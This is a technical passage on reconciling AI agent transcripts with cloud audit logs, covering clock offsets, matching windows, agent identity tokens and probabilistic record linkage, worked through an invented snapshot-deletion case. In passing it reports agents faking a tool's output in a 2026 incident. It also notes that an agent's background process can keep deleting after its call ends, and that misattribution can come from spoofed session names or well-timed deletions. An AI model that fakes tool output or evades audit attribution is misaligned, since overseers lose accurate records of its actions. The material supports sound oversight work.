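The second formula subtracts the time the server spent on the request, leaving only the network time. Suppose the cloud had logged A1's request arriving at 10:00:07.5 and the reply leaving at 10:00:07.9. The offset would still be 2.4 seconds, but the delay would fall from 0.6 to 0.2 seconds, and the uncertainty from 0.3 to 0.1. Ordinary audit logs often have only one time per request, so an investigator usually has to accept the larger uncertainty.

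### How drift widens the limits

An offset measured at ten in the morning is less certain by the afternoon. Engineers express drift in parts per million: a clock with an error of one part per million gains or loses one microsecond every second. In NTP's error estimate, the uncertainty typically grows by 15 parts per million between measurements, or about 1.3 seconds a day. If two clocks could drift that much in opposite directions, the uncertainty about their offset would grow twice as fast. For the example, T seconds after A1, it would be:

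uncertainty = 0.3 + 0.00003 × T seconds

By the end of cleanup.sh, 29 seconds after A1 began, drift has added less than a thousandth of a second. A day later it could have added 2.6 seconds, for a total of about 2.9 seconds. The rate of 15 parts per million applies to clocks that NTP is correcting, and an uncorrected clock may drift faster. Mills mentions a case in which two clocks' rates differ by 100 parts per million, which would put them 8.6 seconds further apart each day.

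For a long run, the analyst should therefore measure the offset at the beginning and end, and preferably several times in between. If the offset changed steadily, the analyst can estimate it at any moment by interpolating between the measurements.

Under Mills's design, NTP software corrects a small clock error gradually but resets the clock at once if the error exceeds a threshold. If a reset moves the clock backwards, later actions can have earlier timestamps than the ones before them. A reset usually shows up as two offset measurements that differ by more than drift could explain. The analyst then needs separate offsets for the records before and after the reset.

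### What the standards provide

NTP is designed to keep each computer's clock close to UTC. The software compares several time servers, discards those whose time is inconsistent with the others, and combines the rest. It also calculates a maximum error, which is half the total network delay to the reference clock plus a term that grows with the time since the last measurement. If both sides had logged their maximum errors, an investigator could add them to get a limit on the offset without matching any events. With a maximum error of 0.05 seconds on each side, the two clocks could differ by at most 0.1 seconds. The offset in the example is at least 2.1 seconds, so at least one clock was off by more than 0.05 seconds.

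NIST's control AU-8 requires an organisation to timestamp audit records using internal system clocks. The times must be in UTC, have a fixed offset from UTC, or include the offset in the timestamp, which deals with the time-zone problem. The organisation chooses the precision, but FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, sets it at one second, according to myctrl.tools' *AU-8 Time Stamps*.

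NIST calls this precision "granularity", meaning how closely system clocks agree with reference clocks, for example to within tens or hundreds of milliseconds. Many readers would take the word to mean the smallest unit in a timestamp. On that reading, the times in the example would meet a one-second requirement because they have a decimal place, even though the clocks disagree by more than two seconds.

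Two other controls come closer to what reconciliation needs. SC-45, as reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *SC-45 System Time Synchronization*, requires organisations to synchronise clocks within and between systems. An optional addition to AU-12 specifies a single audit trail in which timestamps from different components agree to within a stated tolerance. That tolerance would be a good starting point for deciding how far apart the timestamps of two matching entries may be.

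These controls help most when one organisation runs both systems. NIST has a control for coordinating audit information between organisations, AU-16, but its discussion mainly covers preserving people's identities and sharing records. Two companies that expect to compare logs would have to agree on clock accuracy themselves.

### Choosing a matching window

A matching window is the range of times in which an analyst looks for an event's counterpart. For an action recorded on the agent platform's clock, the window on the cloud's clock should run from the action's start time plus the smallest possible offset to its end time plus the largest. Both offsets should already allow for drift and rounding.

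With the example's offset of 2.1 to 2.7 seconds, this gives the following windows. A3 has no reply time, so the table allows five seconds, about eight times as long as A1 took.

| Agent-side event | Time on the agent platform's clock | Window on the cloud's clock | Deletions inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 10:00:05.0 to 10:00:05.6 | 10:00:07.1 to 10:00:08.3 | D1 |
| A2 | 10:00:20.0 to 10:00:34.0 | 10:00:22.1 to 10:00:36.7 | D2, D3 |
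| A3 | 10:00:40.0 to 10:00:45.0 | 10:00:42.1 to 10:00:47.7 | None |

A difference between the clocks cannot explain why A3 has no counterpart, because the next deletion in the cloud log, D4, comes more than 40 seconds after A3's window closes.

A window that is too narrow separates entries for the same action. AgentSight's window of 100 to 500 milliseconds is reasonable because one machine timestamps both the model's replies and the system calls. If an analyst applied that window to A1 and the cloud log without correcting the offset, D1 would fall outside it. The analyst would then see two unmatched events, an apparently false report from the agent and an apparently unauthorised deletion, even though the agent had made one deletion and reported it truthfully.

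A window that is too wide produces matches by chance. If unrelated events of the same kind arrive at random at a rate of λ per second, a window of w seconds will contain λw of them on average. The probability that it contains at least one is:

P = 1 − e^(−λw)

If a busier account made 600 unrelated deletions an hour, or one every six seconds, the 1.2-second window for A1 would contain at least one of them about 18 per cent of the time. A 30-second window would contain five on average and would almost never be empty. Backup jobs tend to work in bursts, so the real risk would be higher at some times of day and lower at others.

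Chance matches are more dangerous than missed ones. An unmatched event prompts someone to look, but a false match can make an unauthorised deletion look approved by pairing it with the approval for another call. Widening the window until every event has a match hides the events analysts are looking for. It is safer to calculate the window first and treat whatever falls outside it as unexplained. Where the window has to be wide, the match should also depend on other details, such as the snapshot name.

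### Transcripts without times

Sometimes the agent-side record has no timestamps for individual actions. The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined from the July 2026 incident had only approximate start and end times. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct the missing timestamps with the time and computing power available.

The investigators looked for places where an agent had learned the time from its surroundings, for example by running the "date" command or receiving a web response with a current date. They rejected readings that conflicted with the transcript's start and end times or with the order of its entries. For the messages between two readings, they assumed that each took the same amount of time. If the k-th message lies between readings at messages i and j, its estimated time is:

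T(k) = T(i) + (k − i) / (j − i) × (T(j) − T(i))

Suppose message 100 has a reading of 10:00 and message 120 has one of 10:10. Message 105 is a quarter of the way from the first to the second, so its estimated time is 10:02:30. If the agent had spent the first nine minutes waiting for one slow command, the estimate would be more than six minutes too early.

To test the method, the investigators removed known readings one at a time and estimated each from the others. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was about 12 seconds. Ninety per cent of the estimates were within about a minute and 99.8 per cent within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. Readings tend to cluster, so the tests mostly covered the parts of transcripts where estimating was easiest. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions. The investigators' times were accurate to within a few seconds for the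 ten actions that had their own readings, and to within a few minutes for the ten estimated between readings.

The investigators note in their graph captions that the timestamps may have small errors. The timestamps are accurate enough for graphs of hourly activity but much less suitable for pairing individual events. In the tests, a window of 12 seconds on either side would have missed about half of the true times, and a window of one minute about a tenth. A five-minute window would have missed very few, but in a busy log it would also include many unrelated events.

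Errors of this size can also change which agent appears to have acted first. Wijk and colleagues found three agents that seemed to have faked a tool's output before the agent whose method later spread. They were not sure why the earlier methods had not caught on. One explanation they considered was that their timestamps were wrong, in which case the three agents may not have been first.

### Ordering events without clocks

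Two events can have a definite order even if nobody knows when either of them happened. A cloud service cannot answer a request before receiving it, whatever the clocks show. Lamport turned this into a definition of "happened before" that needs no clocks. For Lamport, a process is a series of events in a known order, and processes communicate by sending messages. Event a happened before event b if any of these is true:

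- a and b belong to the same process, and a comes first.
- a is the sending of a message, and b is the receipt of that message.
- a happened before some third event, and that event happened before b.

Lamport calls two events concurrent if neither happened before the other. This means that no chain of messages connects them, so neither could have caused the other. Events that are concurrent in this sense may be hours apart.

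The limits on the offset came from the order of events. The platform sent A1's request before the cloud stamped D1, and the cloud stamped D1 before the platform received the reply. If the agent waited for that reply before starting cleanup.sh, D1 happened before the script started. That order would hold even if one clock were off by a day.

The order of D2 and the start of the script depends on whether the script or the backup job made the request. If the script made it, the start of the script happened before D2. If the backup job made it and had exchanged no messages with the agent, the two events are concurrent. A timeline sorted by timestamp would put one above the other in either case. Lamport's relation is only a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs of events unordered, so a timeline that ranks every event shows more order than the evidence supports.

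Software can track this order with counters. In Lamport's scheme, each process increases its counter between events and attaches the current value to every message. A process that receives a message moves its own counter past the value in the message. If event a happened before event b, a has the lower number. A lower number alone does not show that a happened before b, because the two events may be unconnected.

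Agent software often has a simpler counter that covers only one session. Anthropic's Cowork, a desktop agent, numbers its events, and Anthropic recommends sorting them by timestamp and using the numbers to order events with the same timestamp. If a session stops and later resumes, it keeps its identifier but the numbering starts again, so sorting by number alone would mix events from before and after the break.

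Investigators can match records from different systems mainly by their identifiers. An AWS request identifier connects a request to its log entry. A trace identifier can connect a longer chain, because each program passes it on to the next. According to Anthropic, an application that starts Claude Code can pass on its own trace identifier, so that the application's and the agent's log entries share it. Using the additional links that show which operation started which, an investigator can follow the chain from the application to the agent's actions without comparing the two systems' clocks.

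An investigator can trust a request identifier more than a trace identifier. The cloud service generates the request identifier, so an agent can't choose it, although a dishonest agent platform could copy one into the wrong entry. Any program in the chain could replace a trace identifier with another.

Some causes also leave no trace in either record. Lamport gives the example of someone who makes a request on one computer and then telephones a friend in another city, who makes a second request on another computer. The second request may get the earlier timestamp, and the computers cannot detect the mistake because the call took place outside the system. The same gap occurs when a colleague phones an administrator about a suspicious deletion and the administrator then revokes a token. The deletion led to the revocation, but an investigator would learn of the connection only by asking one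 of them about the call.

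## Matching identities across the records

Timestamps cannot separate D2 from D3 in the invented example, because both deletions happened while cleanup.sh was running. The cloud audit log attributes all four deletions to svc-ops, the account the agent shares with the backup job. To find out which program deleted which snapshot, an investigator has to follow a chain of identities from each log entry back to a process, a run and a person.

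### The identities behind one action

A single deletion can involve eight identities. A person asks for the work, an agent product takes it on and a model chooses the commands. The work belongs to one run, and the agent may create a sub-agent to do part of it. A process on a machine then sends the request with a credential that the cloud accepts. The table shows where an investigator can usually find each identity.

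| Identity | Agent-side record | Endpoint sensor | Cloud audit log | How the chain can break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person who asked | Usually | Only the account running the process | Only if the credential identifies the person | The agent works under a service account |
| Agent product | Yes | Name of the program | Sometimes | The agent starts an ordinary program, which makes the request |
| Model | Usually | No | No | The product switches models during a run |
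| Run | Yes | No | Only if the credential or session name identifies it | One credential serves many runs |
| Sub-agent | Sometimes | Only if it has its own process | Rarely | Sub-agents share a process and a token |
| Credential | Rarely | Rarely | Yes | Several programs hold the same one |
| Process | Rarely | Yes | No | A tool server on another machine makes the request |
| Machine | Sometimes | Yes | Only a network address | Machines share an address, or it passes from one to another |

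The hook log that Elastic built for its developers' coding agent covers much of the agent-side column. It records the user, their email address, the machine, the session, the model, and the start and end of each sub-agent. It also shows whether the agent ran in Cursor's editor, its command-line version or a remote session. Nearly a fifth of the events came from the command-line version, which automated jobs can also use, so the "user" in an entry may not be a person at a keyboard. There were nearly 900 users and more machines than users, so a user's name alone may not identify the machine.

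Sub-agents are harder to tell apart from outside. Zheng and colleagues used AgentSight to monitor six Claude Code sub-agents working on the same code, and had 3,153 events after merging. They could see that the agents delayed each other by locking files, but they did not measure how often AgentSight attributed an event to the right sub-agent. If all six work inside one program, process ancestry can trace an event to that program but not to a particular sub-agent.

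The chain can also break at a tool server, a program that gives agents access to another service. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI systems to tools and data. If the agent presents its own token to the tool server but the server calls the cloud with a different credential, the cloud audit log shows the server's account regardless of which agent made the call. Elastic found more than 300 different MCP servers in use, 86 per cent of them used by only one or two people. A security team may not know that such a server exists or which credentials it holds.

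### One credential per run

The most direct way to keep requests traceable to a run is to give every run its own credential. The agent platform requests a new credential when the run starts and stores the credential's identifier with the run's. If the cloud service logs the same identifier with each request, an investigator can look up the run without comparing timestamps. The logs should include the credential's identifier but not its secret, because anyone who can read the secret can use the credential.

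If the company in the example had done this and given the backup job its own account, the cloud audit log alone would have distinguished D3 from the other deletions. It would also have linked D4 to the agent's run, even though S5 appears in no tool call.

Such a match proves that the sender held the run's credential, but not that the agent sent the request. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, warns that static keys and bearer tokens do not prove identity, because they work for anyone who presents them. People often leave them unprotected in settings files and logs. If cleanup.sh had saved the run's token in a shared folder, another program could have used it, and that program's deletions would have appeared to belong to the run.

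A service can reduce this risk by tying each token to a cryptographic key. Under Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), which NIST mentions as a defence against many kinds of token theft, the caller signs a proof for each request with a private key. A copied token is useless without the key, but another program on the agent's machine may also be able to use the key.

Investigators also need an identity that lasts longer than one run. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask whether an agent's identity should be fixed or should change with the task. Reconciliation works best with both. Investigators can use the run's identifier to explain one deletion, and the agent's fixed identifier to find all its other runs once somebody has discovered a fault.

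### Tokens that identify the user and the agent

A credential for a run does not necessarily identify the user. An extension to OAuth, a widely used standard for giving software limited access to a service, lets a single token identify both the user and the agent. The extension, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes two ways for one party to act for another. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, published it in 2020 as RFC 8693.

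When an agent impersonates a user, its token identifies only the user, so the service cannot tell the two apart. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the token shows that it is acting for the user, so the service can log both from the token.

To get a delegation token, the agent platform sends two tokens to an authorization server, which is the system that issues tokens. The subject token identifies the user and the actor token identifies the agent. The server checks both and issues a new token with the user as its subject. An additional field, the "act" claim, identifies the agent. If the agent then calls a tool server, that server can exchange the token again, and the authorization server can add it to the chain. In the example, the relevant part of the final token might look like this:

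```
{
  "sub": "engineer-17",
  "act": {
    "sub": "snapshot-tool-server",
    "act": {
      "sub": "maintenance-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The outer act claim identifies the current actor, the tool server. The inner one identifies the agent that called it, and the top line identifies the engineer they are both acting for. If the cloud service logged these fields, its records would show the agent as well as the tool server.

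Several parts of this are optional. An exchange without an actor token cannot produce delegation, and even with one, the authorization server decides whether to include the actor in the new token. In the standard's first example, a server exchanges a user's token for a new one so it can call a backend service. The request contains no actor token, and the new token identifies only the user. A tool server that followed this example would pass on the user's identity but not the agent's.

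The standard covers token exchange but not logging, so a company has to check that its services record the act claim. It may also need the authorization server's log, because an exchange creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. An actor's name may be unique only when combined with the name of the system that issued it, so the log should include both. Some tokens identify the user by a pseudonym to protect privacy, so someone has to keep a list matching pseudonyms to people.

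A delegation token is evidence that the authorization server accepted the agent as the user's representative when it issued the token. It does not show that the user asked for a particular deletion. The token's entries for earlier actors in the chain are even weaker evidence. Jones and colleagues treat these entries as information only and forbid services from using them in access decisions. The entries can still help an investigator, but they are only as reliable as the servers that copied them from one token to the next.

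### Workload identities

An authorization server needs a way to check that the program asking for a token is the maintenance agent, and workload identities can provide one. Booth and colleagues suggest SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), a framework for issuing cryptographic identities to running software, and SPIRE, a program that implements it. When a process asks SPIRE for an identity, a component on the same machine checks the process's properties, such as its operating-system account, program file or container. If they match a rule that an administrator has registered, the process gets a short-lived certificate or token, so nobody has to store a password in the agent's settings.

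A SPIFFE certificate proves that the caller has the key for an identity that SPIRE gave to a process matching the rule. How precisely this identifies the caller depends on the rule. If the rule checked only the operating-system account, and the agent and backup job ran under the same account, both would get the same identity and the svc-ops problem would remain. A rule based on containers could separate them, but two runs in one container would still share an identity.

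A workload identity also contains no information about the user, so it is most useful as the actor in a delegation token, where the subject identifies the user.

These methods are difficult to apply to an agent that runs under a developer's own account on a laptop. NIST warns that such an agent can impersonate the developer, and that local deployment makes a central register of agents hard to maintain. Like Goli, NIST recommends giving each agent its own identity, linked to the user or system that operates it.

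### Session names and trace identifiers

Some cloud services let the caller name a temporary session. On AWS, a program can supply a session name when it requests temporary credentials for a role, which is a set of permissions. CloudTrail, the AWS audit log, then records that name with every action in the session. If the agent platform uses the run's identifier as the session name, the audit log will contain that identifier too.

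The caller chooses the session name, so unless an administrator restricts the choice, a faulty or dishonest program can use the name of another run. A program can also pick a new session name when it uses one role to obtain another. AWS has a separate field, the source identity, that stays the same through such changes once it is set. When programs on an AWS virtual machine use the role attached to it, the session name is the machine's identifier, so an agent and a backup job on that machine would have the same session name.

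Several services can pass along a trace identifier with a request, but any of them could replace it, and it does not authenticate anyone. Many cloud audit logs have no field for a customer's trace identifier, so the record of the final action, such as a deletion, may not include it.

On the machine itself, environment variables can help match processes to the agent's calls. These are settings that a process normally inherits from the process that started it. If the agent software puts the identifier for call A2 in a variable when it starts cleanup.sh, every process that the script starts will normally have it too, including one that keeps running after the script ends. However, endpoint sensors often leave environment variables out of their logs, partly because the variables may contain passwords.

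### Work at NIST and the IETF

Standards for agent identity are still at an early stage. Booth and colleagues asked for comments between 5 February and 2 April 2026 on questions such as how to bind an agent's identity to a human's and how to achieve non-repudiation, meaning evidence strong enough that nobody can credibly deny an action. They received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

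NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) intends to build example systems from commercial products and publish a practice guide. The listing for Galluzzo's talk on 10 November still described the project as planned. The project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"), has a summary of the comments, and NCCoE accepts new ones on a rolling basis. In September, NIST completed its general guidelines on protecting tokens (NIST, 2026). On 27 October, it published the second post in its series on agent identity, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

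The NCCoE project will begin with agents inside an enterprise and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. This is a sensible start because a company controls its own agents' credentials, but it would not have helped Hugging Face identify OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

Two proposals at the IETF address gaps in RFC 8693. In one of them, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) argues that existing standards provide useful parts but no consistent way to represent delegated actors across token types. Companies therefore invent their own conventions. The proposal would use separate fields for the registered client software, the party that gave the authority and the actor using it. Another field would classify the actor, so an investigator would not have to guess from a name whether it was a person or an agent.

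Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that RFC 8693 permits nested actors but has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating the actor chain over several exchanges. They propose six profiles, which differ in how much of the chain they disclose and whether others can verify it. A profile that discloses only the current actor would protect privacy but leave an investigator to find the earlier actors in other logs.

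Both proposals are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit and which expire after about six months unless renewed. The April version of McGuinness's draft was due to expire on 1 November 2026, and the June version of the other expires on 17 December. NIST also mentions two standards that the IETF is developing: Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE), and Transaction Tokens, which would carry authorization information through a chain of calls by people and agents. A company that needs to reconcile records now will have to build on OAuth, SPIFFE and its cloud provider's own features.

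### When programs share a credential

The company in the example has one service account for two programs, with no delegation tokens or session names. The OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion also involved a shared credential, in that case for a package server, which supplies software that other machines install. In such cases, the best remaining evidence usually comes from the machine that sent the requests.

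Suppose that the agent platform and the backup job run on the same machine, and that its endpoint sensor uses the same clock as the agent platform. The backup job started during the night and was still deleting old snapshots at ten in the morning. The sensor has these entries for the processes behind the four deletions:

| Process | Parent | Start time | Program | Cloud entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
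| 1530 | 812, the scheduler | 02:00:00.0 | Backup job | |
| 2800 | 1 | 09:12:00.0 | Agent platform | |
| 4212 | 2800 | 10:00:05.0 | Cloud program, deleting S1 | D1 |
| 4230 | 2800 | 10:00:20.0 | cleanup.sh | |
| 4231 | 4230 | 10:00:21.2 | Cloud program, deleting S2 | D2 |
| 4238 | 1530 | 10:00:27.2 | Cloud program, deleting S3 | D3 |
| 4245 | 4230 | 10:00:33.5 | Background process | |
| 4301 | 4245 | 10:01:27.2 | Cloud program, deleting S5 | D4 |

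The investigator starts with the snapshot's name and then checks the time. The cloud logged D3, the deletion of S3, at 10:00:30.0. Subtracting the offset of 2.1 to 2.7 seconds gives a time between 10:00:27.3 and 10:00:27.9 on the machine's clock, just after process 4238 started with S3 in its command line. The parent of process 4238 is the backup job, whose parent is the scheduler, and the agent does not appear in this chain.

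By the same method, D1 leads to the agent platform, and D2 leads there through cleanup.sh. The script therefore deleted S2 but not S3.

Matching D4 takes one more step. Process 4301 deleted S5, and its parent was a background process that cleanup.sh had started half a second before finishing. The agent platform logged the call as complete at 10:00:34.0, but the background process kept running, and its child deleted the snapshot nearly a minute later.

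An investigator who looked only at the machine's running processes could miss this. When a parent process ends on Linux, the operating system gives its children a new parent, usually process 1. After 10:00:34.0, the background process would no longer appear connected to cleanup.sh. The sensor's entry from 10:00:33.5 records the original parent.

AgentSight also builds its process tree as programs start, so it would keep this link. But it discards events from processes that the agent did not start, directly or indirectly, to reduce data volume. It would so have no entry for the backup job deleting S3, and an investigator would need another sensor to explain D3.

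Ancestry shows which program started another, but not always what caused an action. If the agent had edited the backup job's list of snapshots to delete, the sensor would still show D3 as the backup job's work. Before ruling out the agent, an investigator should check whether any of its processes changed the job's settings or schedule. The sensor's file-access entries can help with this.

Ancestry may also not be enough to identify a run. If the agent platform were handling five runs at once under process 2800, the new processes could belong to any of them. Here the command and start time of process 4230 match call A2, which links cleanup.sh to the run that made that call. If two runs started the same script at almost the same time, the investigator would need an identifier that the platform had passed to each script.

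Network addresses are less useful here because both programs run on one machine and share its address. They would help more if the programs ran on different machines or if a thief were using the token from elsewhere.

Linux's audit system can give each login a session number, which processes started in that session inherit and keep even if they switch accounts. If an engineer logged in and started the agent by hand, the number links the agent's processes to that login. Services that start automatically often have no such number.

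### Reused process numbers and addresses

A correct match can become wrong later, because operating systems and networks reuse identifiers. Some Linux machines have only about 32,768 process numbers. If one starts 50 processes a second, as it might while an agent compiles a large program, the numbers begin to repeat after about 11 minutes. An investigator who looks up the agent's process 4245 in the afternoon could find that the number now belongs to a text editor.

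Operating systems reuse process numbers, so identifying a process reliably takes its machine, number and start time together. Some sensors combine these into a single identifier that they never reuse. A process in a container can also have one number inside the container and another on the host machine, so the agent platform may log process 17 while the sensor logs the same process as 4245.

Machines can be as short-lived as processes. A company may create a container for one run and delete it minutes later, after which the network gives its address to another container. A list of current addresses then can't identify the container involved in an old event. The investigator needs a record of which container had each address and when.

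Clock uncertainty matters here too. Suppose a container held an address from time a to time b, and the event happened at some point between l and h on the same clock. The address identifies the container with certainty only if the whole range fits inside that period:

a ≤ l and h ≤ b

If the agent had run in a container, D4 could show how this fails. D4's time on the agent platform's clock is between 10:01:27.3 and 10:01:27.9. Suppose the agent's container gave up its address at 10:01:27.5 and another container received it at 10:01:27.7. Either container could have sent the request, and a lookup based on the middle of the range would hide that uncertainty. A container identifier in the request's credentials would show which one sent it, as would a network log with more precise times.

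The same rule applies to machine names, which companies often reuse when they replace a machine. A cloud provider's identifier for a virtual machine is safer because the replacement gets a new one.

### From a credential to a responsible person

The cloud audit log correctly attributes all four deletions to svc-ops, but that identifies only a credential. The sensor and the transcript together connect three of them to the agent's run. Neither result establishes who was responsible.

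| Deletion | Credential | Run | People whose part needs checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | svc-ops | The agent's run, through A1 | Whoever requested the work and whoever approved the call |
| D2 | svc-ops | The agent's run, through A2 | The same people, and the author of cleanup.sh |
| D3 | svc-ops | None | The owner of the backup job |
| D4 | svc-ops | The agent's run, through a process left over from A2 | The same people as for D2 |

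Different decisions need different levels of attribution. A security team that suspects theft can revoke a credential without knowing which run used it, though revoking every credential for svc-ops would also stop the backups. Somebody who wants to correct the agent's instructions has to find the run and read its transcript. Holding a person responsible requires evidence of what that person asked for, knew or should have prevented.

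Even a credential that belongs to one person may misidentify who acted. NIST warns that people often share their own credentials with agents, and that an agent running under a user's account may act without the user's full understanding or consent. Elicitation, an MCP feature that lets software ask the user for more information during a task, can also be misused to ask for passwords. The agent could then sign in as the user, and the service's log would show the user's account for actions the user never saw. Companies that serve the public have even less evidence of who acted, because they do not control their customers' agents and may be unable to tell an agent from a customer.

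An approval is better evidence of a person's involvement, but NIST points out that people who receive too many requests begin to click "allow" without thinking. The approver of A2 may not have known about a background process.

How to interpret D4 depends largely on who wrote cleanup.sh. If the agent wrote it during the run, the transcript should show when it added the line that starts the background process, and perhaps why. If an engineer wrote the script a year earlier, the agent ran an existing tool that happened to leave a process behind. The sensor's file entries or the script's version history would usually show who wrote it.

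## Pairing events and interpreting mismatches

An investigator can use the endpoint sensor's entries to trace the four deletions in the invented example by hand. A company with thousands of agent runs a day needs software to do most of this tracing, so that people see only the entries left unexplained.

### The matching procedure

The software can work through the two records in six steps:

1. Normalise the fields. Convert both records to one clock and use one name for each account, action and object. The agent platform may log "S1" where the cloud logs a long identifier that includes the region. Remove duplicate copies of an entry, but keep the original values, because a faulty conversion can create a mismatch.
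2. Join on exact identifiers. If the agent platform saved the cloud's request identifier, that identifier pairs the two entries. An object's name also works if the action can happen only once, as with A1 and D1. Check that the other fields are plausible, since two entries with one identifier but times hours apart may point to a copied or reused value.
3. Find candidates by time and identity. For each remaining tool call, select entries for the same kind of action that came from the agent's machine or from an account it can use. Search a longer period than the matching window. For A2, this could be all snapshot deletions within about five minutes.
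4. Score each candidate pair by how well its fields agree.
5. Allow one call to match many effects, but normally link each effect to only one call.
6. Classify what remains. An unmatched entry may belong to another actor, have a known technical cause or need an investigation.

Two files of 100,000 entries contain ten billion possible pairs, so searching for candidates first greatly reduces the number the software has to score. However, the software never scores a true pair that falls outside the search. D4 came 53 seconds after A2's matching window ended, so a search limited to that window would have missed any connection between them.

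Timestamps alone are often too unreliable for finding matching records. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian et al., 2026) describes a search for documented attacks in a large public set of system logs. The official timeline often differed from the logs by several seconds, so the researchers noted up to eight details of each attack, including the file, process number, network address and user, and searched for matching entries near the stated time.

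The rule in step 5 differs from ordinary record matching, which usually looks for two descriptions of one person. *Analysis of Linked Files* (2024) points out that standard scoring judges each pair separately and often links several records to one. It is normal for one agent call to have several effects. In the run that Bühler and colleagues recorded, one action made 35 connections to Crossref, and a strict one-to-one matcher would have reported 34 as unexplained. Two calls for one deletion are more suspicious, though the agent may have retried after a timeout.

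### Scoring a pair

If no identifier settles a pair, the software has to combine weaker evidence. Fellegi and Sunter (1969), in *A Theory for Record Linkage*, gave a method for this that statisticians still use to match files about people. It compares two records field by field and needs two probabilities for each field:

- m is the chance that the field agrees if the two entries describe the same action.
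- u is the chance that the field agrees if they do not.

A field that agrees adds log₂(m/u) to the score, and a field that disagrees adds log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative. The Arizona Department of Health Services' *Probabilistic Rules/Logic* uses the same formulas to find duplicate records. According to *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to the record-linkage program Splink, m mostly measures data quality and u measures coincidence.

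The table gives illustrative values for the snapshot example.

| Field | m | u | Added if it agrees | Added if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account | 0.99 | 0.5 | +0.99 | −5.64 |
| Time window | 0.98 | 0.05 | +4.29 | −5.57 |
| Process ancestry | 0.95 | 0.001 | +9.89 | −4.32 |

Agreement on the account adds little evidence of a match because half of the unrelated deletions also use svc-ops. The u value for time fits A2, whose window lasts 14.6 seconds, if unrelated deletions are spread evenly over a search period of about five minutes. Ancestry agrees if the process that made the request descends from the one that carried out the tool call. A few true pairs fail this test, so its m value is slightly below 1.

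D2 and D3 both agree with A2 on account and time, so they start with the same score, and ancestry then separates them:

D2 or D3, account and time only: 0.99 + 4.29 = 5.3

D2 with ancestry: 0.99 + 4.29 + 9.89 = 15.2

D3 with ancestry: 0.99 + 4.29 − 4.32 = 1.0

Each point doubles the odds that the pair is true. A score of 5.3 multiplies the odds by about 39, and a score of 15.2 by about 37,000. D3's score is still slightly positive even though its ancestry points to the backup job, but a positive score does not make a match likely. That also depends on λ, the share of candidate pairs that are true. Splink includes it as a starting value:

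total = log₂(λ / (1 − λ)) + score

probability = 2^total / (1 + 2^total)

| Pair with A2 | Score | Probability if 1 candidate pair in 20 is true | Probability if 1 in 1,000 is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| D2 or D3, account and time only | 5.3 | 67% | 4% |
| D2, with ancestry | 15.2 | 99.9% | 97% |
| D3, with ancestry | 1.0 | 9% | 0.2% |

A score that is strong evidence of a match in a quiet account may therefore be weak evidence in a busy one. The value of u also depends on which pairs the software compares. If it had searched only inside A2's matching window, every candidate would have agreed on time, so that agreement should add nothing to the score.

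Fellegi and Sunter's method uses two thresholds. The software links pairs above the upper one, rejects pairs below the lower one and leaves those in between for a person to judge. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for given rates of false links and missed links, ranking pairs by the ratio of m to u leaves the fewest pairs undecided. If the company set its thresholds at 3 and 10, the software would link D2 to A2 and reject D3.

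D4 would go to a person. It agrees with A2 on account and ancestry but disagrees on time, which gives 0.99 + 9.89 − 5.57 = 5.3. Before the software considered ancestry, D2 had the same score for different reasons, so the software should store the result for each field as well as the total.

The company needs real values for m and u. It can estimate m by counting how often the other fields agree in pairs already joined by request identifiers, and u by doing the same for pairs known to be false. These estimates may be optimistic, because software that saves request identifiers probably keeps good records in other respects too.

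A missing field should add zero. If the endpoint sensor had been off, both D2 and D3 would stay at 5.3. Software that treated the missing ancestry as a disagreement would lower both to 1.0 and report the agent's own deletion of S2 as unmatched.

### When the scores are misleading

Adding the scores assumes that the fields are independent among true pairs and among false pairs. An error in one field of a true pair must not make an error in another more likely, and the same must hold for accidental agreements in false pairs. Splink's *Fast probabilistic data linkage at scale* gives city and postcode as fields that violate this assumption, since the postcode almost determines the city.

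The same problem would arise if the company added the caller's network address as a fourth field. Every request from svc-ops comes from one machine, so the address agrees whenever the account does and adds no new information. If the address had the same m and u as the account, the score for D3 before ancestry would still rise from 5.3 to 6.3. With one true pair in 20, its apparent probability would rise from 67 to 80 per cent.

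Timing can also depend on the account. During one of the backup job's bursts, an unrelated deletion by svc-ops is more likely than usual to fall inside the window. The simplest remedy is to treat closely related fields as one comparison, with its own m and u. Fellegi and Sunter group the parts of an address this way.

A high match score is weaker evidence when someone may be deliberately imitating the agent, because matching software is designed to handle errors and coincidence. For example, the u for time measures how often an unrelated deletion falls inside the window by accident, but a thief who has the agent's token and can see when it runs could time every deletion to fall inside the window. Fields that an attacker cannot easily choose, such as process ancestry from a protected sensor, are more useful in that case.

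### Classifying the snapshot deletions

The procedure gives these results for the invented example:

| Entries | Classification | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A1 and D1 | Match | Both name S1, which can be deleted only once |
| A2 and D2 | Match | Account, time and ancestry agree |
| D3 | Belongs to another actor | The backup job started the process |
| A3 | No observed effect | The cloud audit log has no deletion of S4 |
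| D4 | No tool call of its own | A process left over from A2 made the request |

The investigator can classify D3 because the sensor identifies the backup job as its source. The job's own log should also list S3. A low score against A2 alone would show only that A2 is an unlikely source, and D3 could still have come from a thief.

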